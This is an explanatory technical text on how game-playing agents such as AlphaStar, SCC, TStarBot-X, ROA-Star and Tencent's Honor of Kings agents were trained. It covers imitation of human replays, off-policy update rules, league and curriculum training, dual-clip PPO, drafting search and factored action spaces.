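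Plain self-play can also cycle through strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes how the two problems make each other worse. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so an agent practises those and neglects the rest. The neglected strategies then look even weaker, though they might be strong with practice. DeepMind had already tried fictitious self-play, the classical remedy for cycling, but it did not produce strong agents.

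### Imitating human players

DeepMind used 971,000 recorded games, or replays, by players with an MMR above 3,500, the top 22 per cent. For each race, it trained a network to predict the human player's next action from what the player had observed so far. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

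Here p is what the human did, q is the network's prediction, and the sum runs over the possible actions a. The result is zero when p and q agree on every action.

Two players in the same position may be following different plans, so the network also received a summary of the player's strategy in that game, called z. One part of z is the build order, the first 20 units and buildings in sequence. The other lists the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared at any time in the game. DeepMind set z to zero in 10 per cent of cases so that the network also learned to play without a prescribed strategy.

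DeepMind then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200 MMR. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, this raised the win rate against StarCraft II's elite bot, its strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, from 87 to 96 per cent. Before any reinforcement learning, the three imitating agents had an average rating of 3,699, which placed them above 84 per cent of ranked players. They could build every unit in the game, and their play varied from game to game. DeepMind valued this variety more than strength because it gave reinforcement learning many strategies to start from.

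Fewer games are sometimes enough for good imitation. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate human players from only 4,638 replays. Its win rate against the elite bot peaked slightly above 70 per cent, about the same as with 105,034 replays and the same training settings. The quality of the games made more difference. Training on 17,173 replays by players rated above 5,300 raised the peak to about 85 per cent. The final network, trained on the full set with larger batches and then fine-tuned on wins by strong players, won 97 per cent. However, a win rate against one bot does not measure how many strategies a network has learned.

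Replays can also be used for reinforcement learning, not only imitation. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later DeepMind project, applied reinforcement learning to a fixed set of human games, and the agent played no new ones during training. Its best agent won 90 per cent of its games against AlphaStar's published imitation agent.

### Keeping human strategies in use

An agent that starts as a good imitator can still forget most of what it learned once it trains only to win. DeepMind therefore penalised each agent throughout reinforcement learning for departing from the imitating network's probabilities. The penalty is another KL divergence, usually with the imitator's policy as p and the agent's as q. Suppose the imitator attacks early half the time and expands its economy the other half. The penalty is 0.51 for an agent that attacks 90 per cent of the time and 1.61 for one that attacks 99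 per cent of the time. The agent can prefer one strategy, but the penalty keeps rising as it gets closer to abandoning the other.

The main agents also received rewards for following human strategies. In some games, the system gave the agent a z drawn at random from the human data. It then compared the agent's build order with the one in z by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If z begins with a pylon, a gateway and a forge, and the agent skips the gateway, the distance is 1. The system also compared the lists of everything built, counting the entries that differed. Each type of reward was active with 25 per cent probability and had its own value function. In other games the agent received no z and chose its own strategy, as it did in its matches against people.

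DeepMind tested these uses of human data by adding them one at a time:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing has a rating of 0, the game's "very easy" bot has 418 and its elite bot has 603. The agent without human data finished well below the "very easy" bot. Starting from imitation made the largest difference, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to the imitator's rating. Reinforcement learning added far more once the penalty and z kept the agent using human strategies.

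The test was short, which limits what it shows about learning without human data. Each run lasted 10 billion steps, a little over two days at the full system's speed, while AlphaStar's league trained for 44 days. The runs also used only one map and Protoss against Protoss. OpenAI Five reached a professional level from random play, but with much longer training and shaped rewards. AlphaStar's experiment shows that human data were essential at this budget with a reward for winning, but not whether a much longer run, or one with shaped rewards, could have succeeded without them.

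### Learning from the result

Apart from the rewards for following z, an AlphaStar agent received a reward only for the result of the game. DeepMind needed update rules that could assign credit for that result across thousands of actions. The rules also had to work with off-policy data, because the learning program used each stretch of play twice while the policy kept changing. DeepMind relied more on correcting for stale data than OpenAI, which had mainly kept its data fresh.

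The correction came from an existing method called V-trace. It caps the probability ratio ρ between the new and old policies at 1:

w = min(1, ρ)

V-trace then works backwards through the recorded play to calculate a target for each situation. In its simplest form, without a discount, the target is

vₜ = (1 − wₜ)V(sₜ) + wₜ(rₜ + vₜ₊₁)

If the new policy is at least as likely as the old one to choose the recorded action, w is 1 and the target follows what actually happened. If the new policy has almost abandoned that action, w is close to 0 and the target falls back on the value function's estimate. The policy then moves in the direction

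wₜ(rₜ + vₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ)) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

This is the policy gradient from the first section, with less weight on actions that the new policy would rarely take.

The weights multiply from step to step, so even small changes in the policy soon cut off information about the result. Ten weights of 0.8 leave only 11 per cent of the signal. The problem is worse in StarCraft II because different actions, such as sending a unit to one of two neighbouring points or the other, can have nearly the same effect. To preserve more of the signal, DeepMind treated the type of action, the delay before the next one and the remaining details as independent choices, and updated them separately.

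For the value function, DeepMind used a method called TD(λ), which mixes the estimate for the next situation with what happened later:

Gₜ = rₜ + (1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁

The target depends only on the next reward and value estimate when λ = 0, and is the actual result of the game when λ = 1. Training moves V(sₜ) towards Gₜ. DeepMind did not correct these targets for old data, accepting some bias for less noise. During training, the value function also took the opponent's observations as input.

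Vinyals and colleagues added a new rule, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), which learns from the good parts of a game even if the agent later loses. It calculates a return U as follows:

Uₜ = rₜ + Uₜ₊₁, if rₜ₊₁ + V(sₜ₊₂) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁)

Uₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), otherwise

The condition holds when the agent's next action turned out at least as well as the value function predicted. In that case, the calculation continues along the recorded play. Otherwise, it stops and uses the value estimate from before the mistake. The policy then moves in the direction wₜ(Uₜ − V(sₜ)) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

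Suppose an agent prepares a strong attack, and its value estimate rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.3 and then 0.5. It then blunders, the estimate falls to −0.4, and it loses. Scoring by the final result alone gives the opening move −1. UPGO uses the 0.5 estimate from just before the blunder, so the opening move gets +0.5. UPGO is optimistic because a rise in the estimate may come from an opponent's mistake as well as from good play.

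DeepMind measured the effect of these rules by training agents against a fixed set of ten league exploiters. With V-trace alone, the average win rate was 49 per cent. Adding TD(λ) raised it to 73 per cent, and UPGO then raised it to 82. The choice of V-trace may have mattered less. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared V-trace with a version of PPO, using UPGO in both cases, and found little difference over five days.

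### How the league worked

DeepMind trained twelve agents at the same time. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time, the system added a frozen copy of an agent, called a player, to the league as a possible opponent. The league had almost 900 players by the end of training.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
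| Purpose | Beat every opponent | Find weaknesses in the main agents | Find weaknesses shared by the whole league |
| Opponents | Current main agents (35%); all past players (50%); past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Current main agents, with some matches against their past versions if it wins less than 20% | All past players |
| When the system saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
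| When it returns to the imitating network | Never | After every saved copy | After a saved copy, with a probability of 25% |

Two billion steps took about 11 hours. If a main agent had no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, it spent the remaining 15 per cent of its matches on self-play.

Suppose a main exploiter finds an early attack that the main agents cannot stop. Once it wins more than 70 per cent of its games against all three main agents, the system saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the network trained to imitate human players, so that it can look for a different weakness. The saved copy stays in the league, so the main agents keep playing against it until they learn to stop the attack, and still face it if they later forget how.

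DeepMind compares an exploiter to a training partner who practises one strategy to expose a friend's weaknesses. A main agent trained only against strong general players might never face such a strategy, because those players would gain little from using it.

### Choosing past opponents

Fictitious self-play gives every past player the same chance of selection. In a league of hundreds, this wastes many games on opponents that the agent beats nearly every time. DeepMind instead used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which depends on the agent's current win rate x against each player. The probability of choosing player B is

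f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

The sum runs over all the candidates C, and f is a weighting function. The usual choice was

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

The exponent p sets how strongly the agent concentrates on its hardest opponents. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, DeepMind used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the same strength. The table shows how the two functions divide games among three opponents, taking p = 2 as an example:

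| Agent's win rate | Equal selection | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The first function gives the agent more games against opponents it still needs to learn to beat. The second gives it more games that it could either win or lose, which is useful when the hardest opponents beat it almost every time and it learns little from them.

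The difference grows when a league contains one dangerous specialist. Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of its games against each of 99 players and 20 per cent against a single exploiter. Equal selection would give the exploiter 1 per cent of the games, so the agent could largely ignore it and still have a high average win rate. With (1 − x)², the exploiter gets about 39 per cent, so the agent trains for something closer to its worst result than its average one.

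### Did the league solve the problem of cycles?

DeepMind compared four ways of choosing opponents, without any exploiters. It measured each agent's Elo and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over time:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
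| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the best one tested, but it lost more often than it won against at least one of its older versions. Mixing in past opponents added only 21 Elo points but largely removed this weakness. All four agents in the comparison also used human data to keep their strategies varied, so self-play without that data may cycle between strategies more than these results show.

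Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation that more agents require. The test opponents also included 20 early league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training, so agents that had practised against exploiters may have had an advantage.

DeepMind also compared whole leagues using relative population performance. This treats each league as one player that can choose any of its agents for a match. If M contains the win rates between the agents of two leagues, and p and q are the leagues' equilibrium mixtures, the score is

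pᵀMq

The league's score rose from 6 per cent with only main agents to 35 per cent when main exploiters were added, and to 62 per cent with all three types of agent. A high score means that a league can exploit its rival without being easy to exploit in return. But exploiters also give a league more agents to choose from, so the increase doesn't come only from better main agents.

In the full league, newer main agents consistently beat older ones, which fits the few cycles that Vinyals and colleagues counted among main agents alone. They also calculated the Nash equilibrium among all players saved up to each point in training, and recent players received most of the weight. One player entered the equilibrium on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely overtaken it. The main agents were therefore improving rather than rotating through old strategies, at least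 against the opponents the league had produced.

The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left. The exploiters may instead have become too weak to find them. The exploiters were repeatedly reset to the network trained to imitate human replays, while the main agents never were, so each new exploiter started further behind. Han and colleagues argued that DeepMind could have made better use of the computation used to train the exploiters. Later teams tried to make the exploiters stronger.

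### What later StarCraft II agents changed

Three projects trained agents for the full game with the same basic design: StarCraft Commander (SCC) by Wang and colleagues, TStarBot-X by Han and colleagues, and ROA-Star, which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. All three began with human replays and then used a league of main agents and exploiters. They also kept z and a penalty for departing from human play.

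| | AlphaStar | SCC | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races played by the main agents | All three | Terran | Zerg | Protoss |
| Human replays | 971,000 | 105,034 | 309,571 | 120,938 |
| Simultaneous matches for each main agent | 16,000 | 1,000 | About 2,200 | 2,400 |
| Training steps per second for each main agent | 50,000 | 800 | About 6,700 | 11,000 |
| League training | 44 days | 58 days | 57 days | 50 days |

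These savings come partly from an easier task. The three later agents trained on one map and only against their own race, while AlphaStar learned all three races on four maps. Even so, the results show that a league can produce a strong player without DeepMind's resources. In June 2020, SCC beat two professional champions 2–0 each. Each of its agents had played about 30 years of StarCraft II, compared with 200 for each of AlphaStar's.

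Simply shrinking AlphaStar's league did not work for Han and colleagues. They copied its design with one main agent and four exploiters, but processed data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's total speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of unit. Training the exploiters for as many steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days between resets, and with fewer steps, the exploiters could not catch up with the main agent. Their network trained to imitate human players was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each reset set an exploiter back further.

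Han and colleagues made several changes to restore variety. They fine-tuned copies of the imitating network on six groups of human games, each built around a particular unit or strategy, and started different exploiters from these copies. Exploiters could also continue from an earlier version that won 20 to 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, instead of always starting again. Hand-written rules guided the main agent in a few situations, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft. Late in training, the team added a second penalty that, during the first four minutes of a game, kept the agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier. This let the agent move gradually away from the weak imitator, and its strength rose sharply. The new exploiters and the second penalty also did better in week-long comparisons, although the team lacked the resources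 to repeat its full experiment.

Wang and colleagues also found that exploiters took longer and longer to train from the imitating network. They therefore used agent branching, which starts a new exploiter from the current main agent and rewards it for following a chosen z. This helped with the reaper rush, an early attack that people often use but that exploiters rarely learned to execute well when they were rewarded only for winning. Once branching had produced a strong version of the rush, the main agent learned to defend against it. The team also trained three main agents instead of one for its single race, and these developed different styles of play. They replaced AlphaStar's V-trace with a modified PPO, so V-trace was not essential either.

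Huang and colleagues used two more specialised kinds of exploiter. Some started from the latest main agent and practised the human strategies with which it won most often, to find flaws in how the main agent carried them out. Others started from the imitating network and practised strategies that the main agent followed poorly. In this setup, agents could easily game AlphaStar's reward for following z by building the common units in a strategy and skipping the crucial ones, so Huang and colleagues rewarded each correct item in the build order only until the first mistake. They also trained their agents to predict the opponent's strategy and rewarded them for scouting.

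ROA-Star's developers compared it with their own copy of AlphaStar after training both for ten days on the same amount of hardware. Each was tested against every agent from both leagues. ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any agent was 44 per cent, and the copy's was 1 per cent. Their average win rates were closer, at 84 and 70 per cent. ROA-Star's better scouting contributed to this result, but shorter tests also favoured the new exploiters on their own. The copy had far fewer resources than the original AlphaStar, so its 1 per cent win rate is not an estimate of the original's weakness. The comparison does show that a league can produce an agent with a good average record that still loses almost every game against a particular opponent.

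Other researchers avoided the computation that a league requires. Liu, Pang and colleagues, in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, reduced the number of choices by extracting common sequences of actions from expert games and letting the agent select whole sequences. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes a small system that combined imitation with training against built-in bots. It could compete with some of those bots, which play far below professional level.

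More recent StarCraft II research also studies problems other than training full-game agents in leagues. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) focuses on controlling units in combat, while *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) tests language models by having them play against one another and the built-in bots.

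## How did Tencent's agents learn to play forty Honor of Kings heroes?

StarCraft II has three races, so DeepMind could train a separate main agent for each. Five-a-side Honor of Kings does not divide up so easily, because every match combines ten different heroes. A pool of 17 heroes, the number OpenAI Five supported, allows 4,900,896 lineups. A pool of forty allows 213,610,453,056, which is 43,586 times as many. The count comes from choosing ten heroes from the pool and then five of those ten for the first team:

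C(40, 10) × C(10, 5) = 847,660,528 × 252

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

These combinations matter because a hero's best play depends on the other nine. In *Which Heroes to Pick?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the example of Ming Shiyin, who strengthens his allies' normal attacks and so suits a team with the marksman Hou Yi. If self-play draws lineups at random from a large pool, an agent almost never meets the same combination twice. According to *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learning can then collapse, and OpenAI found training unacceptably slow when it tried 25 heroes.

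### One hero at a time

Tencent had started with a much smaller problem, one-against-one matches. In *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained agents that later beat professional players in these matches. In formal one-against-one matches, both players pick the same hero, so there are no lineups to learn. Training one hero took about 80 hours on 48 GPUs and 18,000 CPU cores, which produced about 500 years of play each day. After about six hours of training, the agent for the marksman Di Renjie beat the game's built-in program every time. It reached the level of the top 1 per cent of players after about 30 hours and was comparable to professionals after 70.

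Ye and colleagues tested three parts of the design on this hero. An action mask removes choices that the game doesn't allow or that make no sense, target attention helps the network select a unit to attack, and the LSTM provides memory.

| Version | Win rate against the basic version | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | – | 80 hours |
| With the action mask | 50.5% | 65 hours |
| With target attention | 75% | 90 hours |
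| With the LSTM | 73% | 100 hours |
| With all three | 90% | 80 hours |

The mask made training faster without making the agent stronger. Target attention and the LSTM did the reverse.

Training forty heroes separately at this rate would take about 154,000 GPU-hours, and the agents would have no experience of playing in a team.

### A curriculum of lineups

For the five-a-side game, Tencent developed curriculum self-play learning. The name comes from curriculum learning, the practice of giving a network easier examples before harder ones. The method has three phases, and each ended when the agent's Elo stopped rising:

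1. Tencent divided the forty heroes into four groups of ten and split each group into two fixed teams of five. A separate network, called a teacher, learned to play each group through self-play.
2. A larger network, the student, learned to imitate all four teachers. Researchers call this distillation.
3. The student continued with self-play, in lineups that the system drew at random from all forty heroes.

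Each teacher had 9 million parameters and the student had 17 million, about a ninth as many as OpenAI Five. Tencent used records of human matches to find teams that beat each other about half the time. Balanced teams worked better, probably because an agent learns little from one-sided matches. The curriculum did not otherwise use human games, whereas AlphaStar's agents began by imitating them.

The four teachers together covered four of more than 213 billion possible lineups. Athena, for example, always played beside Consort Yu, Wu Zetian, Zhang Fei and Cao Cao, against the same five opponents. After distillation, the student could move, fight and use skills with every hero, but it had used each hero in only one lineup. It had to learn all other combinations in the third phase, but it did not have to learn the controls and the teamwork at the same time.

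### Distilling four teachers into one student

During distillation, the student played matches in the teachers' four fixed lineups. For each situation it reached, the teacher for that lineup supplied its own action probabilities and value estimates. Training then reduced the difference between the two networks:

L = Σᵢ E[ Σₜ H(πᵢ(sₜ), π(sₜ)) + Σₖ (Vᵢᵏ(sₜ) − Vᵏ(sₜ))² ]

Here i is the teacher, t is the time step, and π and V without an i belong to the student. The index k runs over the five parts of the value function, which a later part of this section explains. The first term compares the policies and the second compares the value estimates. H is the cross-entropy:

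H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

Suppose the teacher attacks with 80 per cent probability and retreats with 20 per cent. A student that gives each action 50 per cent has a cross-entropy of 0.69. If it matches the teacher exactly, the cross-entropy falls to 0.50, the lowest possible. Cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence, which DeepMind used for imitation, only by an amount that the student cannot change, so minimising either one pushes the student towards the same probabilities.

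The student plays the matches itself because its early mistakes lead to positions that rarely or never occur in a teacher's own games, and it needs to learn how to recover from them. Distillation took 48 hours whether there were two teachers or four, and the student finished with an Elo slightly below its teachers'.

### Comparison with random lineups

Tencent compared the curriculum with a baseline that drew lineups at random from the start. Both used 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs.

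| Heroes | Method | Teachers | Distillation | Random lineups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Baseline | – | – | 192 hours | 192 hours |
| 20 | Curriculum | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| 40 | Baseline | – | – | Over 480 hours, without converging | Over 480 hours |
| 40 | Curriculum | 144 hours | 48 hours | 144 hours | 336 hours |

The target was the Elo of an agent trained with only ten heroes, which reaches professional level quickly. With forty heroes, the baseline was still about 400 points below that target after 480 hours. Tencent ran it for three more days, but it did not reach the target.

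Doubling the pool from 20 to 40 heroes multiplies the number of possible lineups by 4,588, but the third phase took only six times as long, so the student must have applied much of what it learned in one lineup to others. Sharing one network also saved computation. The whole curriculum used about 108,000 GPU-hours, fewer than forty separate one-against-one agents would need at the earlier rate, although the two projects may have used different GPUs.

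The evidence for the curriculum itself is less complete. Tencent built the baseline on its own system to represent OpenAI's method, so the comparison does not show how OpenAI's code would have performed. NeurIPS reviewers of *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* asked whether the learning curves came from single runs or averages. One argued that the system had too many interacting parts to credit the whole difference to the curriculum. Tencent tested the curriculum as a whole, so it is unclear whether the fixed lineups, the smaller teachers or the distillation helped most. A run that simply added heroes a few at a time would have been a useful comparison.

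Few other groups could repeat the work to find out. It used 320 GPUs, far fewer than OpenAI used, but one reviewer noted that this is still more than most researchers can get. Tencent's cluster could run six or seven experiments of this size at once.

### Dual-clip PPO

Tencent also had to train on off-policy data, which came from many versions of the policy, some very different from the current one. Ye and colleagues therefore modified PPO to cope with large probability ratios.

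Ordinary PPO limits the ratio for a good action that has become more likely, but not for a bad one. Suppose an old version of the policy chose a risky attack with a probability of 2 per cent, and the current version would choose it with a probability of 20 per cent. The ratio ρ is 10. If the attack turned out badly, with an advantage of −1, PPO compares two values:

- without clipping, 10 × −1 = −10
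- with the ratio clipped at 1.2, 1.2 × −1 = −1.2

PPO takes the smaller value, −10, so this single decision changes the network ten times as strongly as it would if the data were fresh. A larger ratio would have an even greater effect, and a few such samples can destabilise training.

Dual-clip PPO adds a lower limit when the advantage is negative:

max( min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), cA )

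Tencent set c to 3 and ε to 0.2. In the example, the objective is the larger of −10 and −3, which is −3. The table shows other ratios for the same advantage of −1:

| Ratio | PPO | Dual-clip PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 10 | −10 | −3 |
| 50 | −50 | −3 |

Above a ratio of 3, the objective is flat, so the sample has no effect on the policy. The agent then has to learn from fresher data that the attack is a mistake. This should not take long, because an action with a 20 per cent probability comes up often in new matches.

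In Tencent's tests with forty heroes, dual-clip PPO produced a stronger agent than ordinary PPO with the same training time and hardware. But OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions with ordinary PPO, so the second clip is not essential in a game of this kind. The second clip is an alternative to keeping all the training data as fresh as OpenAI did.

### Five value heads

Tencent also split the value function into five parts, called value heads. Each head estimates the future reward from one group of rewards, instead of the total across all groups. The table gives some of the rewards and their weights.

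| Value head | Examples of rewards |
|---|---|
| Farming | 0.5 for 100 gold; 0.1 for attacking a monster |
| Kills and deaths | 1 for killing an enemy hero; −1 for dying |
| Damage | 0.3 for hurting an enemy hero; up to 3 for the hero's own health |
| Pushing | 1 for attacking turrets; 1 for attacking the enemy base |
| Winning | 2.5 for destroying the enemy base |

Each head learns from its own error, and a weighted sum gives the overall estimate:

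loss = E[ Σₖ (Rᵏ − Vᵏ)² ], with V = Σₖ wₖVᵏ

Rᵏ is the return from the rewards in group k, and wₖ is the weight of that head.

Splitting the estimate helps because errors in a single total can cancel out. Suppose the network overestimates the reward from farming by 1 point and underestimates the reward from pushing by 1 point, and the two heads have equal weight. The total is still right, so training would not correct a single value function. Separate heads would each have an error of 1, and training would correct both. The groups also differ in how often rewards arrive, since gold comes constantly while the reward for destroying the base comes at most once per match.

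Tencent's experts chose the groups using their knowledge of the game and the errors they saw in training. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the network could have discovered such features by itself. In Tencent's tests, the agent reached a higher Elo with the five heads than with a single value function like OpenAI's. Giving the value function information about hidden enemies during training also raised the agent's Elo. The grouping was therefore useful, though a different one might have worked as well. Tencent kept the same five categories in its public one-against-one environment, which *Hokoff* (2024) describes.

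### Drafting

An agent that can play forty heroes also has to choose among them in a draft. The first team picks one hero, the teams then alternate with two picks each, and the second team makes the last pick. OpenAI Five drafted using minimax, an exhaustive search that assumes the opponent always makes the best reply. This was practical with 17 heroes but not with forty.

Tencent instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising picks more often than poor ones. Each round starts from the current draft and follows a sequence of picks until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The search estimates the chance of winning from that position and uses the result to update its estimate for every pick that led there. After many rounds, the agent makes the pick with the best long-term prospects.

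Such a search can't identify the winner at the end of a draft, as it can at the end of a Go game, because the match has yet to be played. Playing thousands of matches for every pick would take far too long, so Tencent trained a small network to predict the win rate of any lineup, using 30 million self-play matches. Those matches can cover at most 0.014 per cent of the possible lineups, so the predictor has to generalise from the combinations in its training data. A second network estimates the value of an unfinished draft. It learned from 10 million simulated drafts, each labelled with the predicted win rate of the final lineup.

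This method won 86 per cent of matches against random picks and 68 per cent against always taking the available hero with the highest win rate, over 1,000 matches for each comparison. The second result shows that the combination of heroes matters as well as their individual strength.

Chen and colleagues later added a policy network that suggests likely picks. Their search chooses the pick a with the highest value of

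Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / n(a)

Q(a) is the average estimate for the pick so far, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, and c is a constant. N is the number of times the search has tried any pick from this position, and n(a) is the number of times it has tried this one. The second part is large when P(a) is high and the search has rarely tried the pick. As n(a) grows, the second part shrinks and Q(a) counts for more.

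Chen and colleagues also dealt with professional series of three or five rounds, in which a team may not pick a hero it used in an earlier round. Their method adds up the predicted results of the current and later rounds, so it can save a strong hero for later. Its predicted win rate against DraftArtist, an earlier tree-search method that considers one round at a time, was 54.8 per cent in single matches and 60.1 per cent in five-round series. Training took about two hours for single matches and 32 hours for five rounds, on 2,400 CPU cores and one GPU. The win rates may be too favourable, because they came from the same predictor that guided the search and no matches were played to check them.

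### Larger hero pools and uses in the game

In October 2020 Tencent was already training an agent to play all 101 heroes then in the game. Chen and colleagues drew their data from self-play matches with 95 heroes, which is evidence that Tencent had gone well beyond forty within months. They were studying drafting and did not report how well the larger agent played against people. The game also keeps adding heroes. Li and colleagues reported 113 in 2025, which allows about 1.56 × 10^16 lineups.

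Tencent has used the training method to build a tool for testing game balance. When designers change a hero's strength, they traditionally wait months for enough people to play the new version on a test server. Self-play agents respond quickly to such changes, and their results show whether the hero now wins too often.

Chen and colleagues report that the average win rates of individual heroes ranged from 41.4 to 55.4 per cent in matches between people in the top 5 per cent, and from 26.4 to 81.9 per cent in matches between agents. They think that similar policies on both sides magnify the differences between heroes, while people's varied play hides them. A hero that dominates in self-play may therefore be ordinary when people play it, so designers still need human matches to judge balance for human players.

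The agents' play also suggested new tactics. Human teams commonly open by sending a marksman and a warrior to the two outer lanes and a mage to the middle, but Tencent's agents seldom did this. A professional coach who tried some of their methods reported slightly more gold and experience in some phases of the game.

Weaker versions of the agents have served as opponents in Honor of Kings itself. Tencent also developed a preliminary agent to take over when a player loses their connection. Epic Games Store's *Honor of Kings* page advertises this feature but does not specify whether it uses reinforcement learning.

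Running a large network for many players is expensive, and phones have limited power. In *Pareto-guided Pipeline for Distilling Featherweight AI Agents in Mobile MOBA Games*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used distillation to shrink an agent for the game's three-against-three mode. They trained student networks of many sizes on 2 million decisions from the original agent's self-play. They then looked for students on the Pareto frontier, those that no other student could beat on one measure without being worse on another.

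| | Teacher | Chosen student |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 16.4 million | 6.0 million |
| Time per decision on a phone | 5.41 milliseconds | 0.44 milliseconds |
| Battery use per game | 7.62 mAh | 0.49 mAh |
| Win rate against the teacher | 50% | 40% |

A win rate of 40 per cent corresponds to a loss of about 70 Elo points, which is modest for a network that runs twelve times as fast. Redesigning the network worked much better than compressing the original. Storing the teacher's numbers at lower precision gave almost the same win rate, but the teacher still took seven times as long per decision as the student. Removing the teacher's weakest connections cut the win rate to 3 per cent.

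The chosen student network has no LSTM. Adding one back raised the win rate by only 0.35 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs, whereas an LSTM had clearly helped in the one-against-one tests of 2019. Yang and colleagues tested only six heroes in eight team combinations, and they measured speed and battery use on recorded situations rather than in live matches. No one has tested whether such a small network could play forty heroes, or do without memory in the five-a-side game.

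## How do the agents choose among so many possible actions?

In Dota 2, a player can attack any one of dozens of units, walk in any direction or aim an ability at a patch of ground. The simplest policy network would have one output for every possible command. A Go program can work this way because a player has at most a few hundred legal moves. Real-time games have far more possible commands, so OpenAI, DeepMind and Tencent all split each action into parts: what to do, to whom, where and when.

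### Splitting a Dota 2 action into parts

An action in OpenAI Five has four parts, as Berner and colleagues describe:

| Part | Options | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Primary action | Up to 30 | Move, attack, or use a particular ability or item |
| Delay | 4 | Which of the next four frames to act on |
| Unit | 189 | The unit to target |
| Offset | 81 | A point on a 9 × 9 grid around the hero or the target |

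The four parts of an action together allow 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. If each combination had its own output, connected to all 4,096 units of the LSTM, those connections alone would need about 7.5 billion parameters, 47 times as many as OpenAI Five has in total. A network that predicts the four parts separately needs only 30 + 4 + 189 + 81 = 304 outputs.

Splitting the action into parts also speeds up learning, because every attack on a weakened enemy trains the same few outputs, whatever the delay or offset. With one output per combination, the network would have to learn the value of attacking that enemy separately for every delay and offset.

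Most actions use only some of the three parameters. Moving takes a delay and an offset, which gives 324 combinations, and attacking takes a delay and a unit, which gives 756. Shrapnel, an ability of the hero Sniper, takes all three and has 61,236. The game ignores the unused parameters, and the training program leaves them out of its updates because they would add only noise. In the two matches against the world champions, a hero had an average of 8.1 primary actions available at each step. The average number of available combinations ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero, and a single ability like Shrapnel can account for most of them.

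OpenAI divided some parts of the action further. For example, it gave teleporting its own output for choosing a unit, separate from the one used in combat. Heroes can teleport across the map to a chosen unit, but they do so rarely, and they choose that unit for different reasons than they choose whom to attack. If both choices had shared one output, the frequent combat decisions would have dominated its training and left too little signal to learn teleporting well.

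### Choosing the parts in order

An AlphaStar action specifies one of several hundred action types, the units that will carry it out, and a target, which is either a unit or a point on a 256 × 256 grid. It also specifies whether to queue or repeat the command and how long to wait before observing the game again. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^26 possible choices per step.

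AlphaStar chooses these parts one after another, and each choice depends on the earlier ones:

π(a | s) = π(a₁ | s) · π(a₂ | s, a₁) · π(a₃ | s, a₁, a₂) · …

Suppose the network chooses to construct a building with a probability of 20 per cent. It then picks a particular worker with a probability of 50 per cent given that choice, and a particular site with a probability of 10 per cent given both earlier choices. The complete command has a probability of 1 per cent. Researchers call this kind of policy autoregressive. Language models produce text in the same way, one piece at a time.

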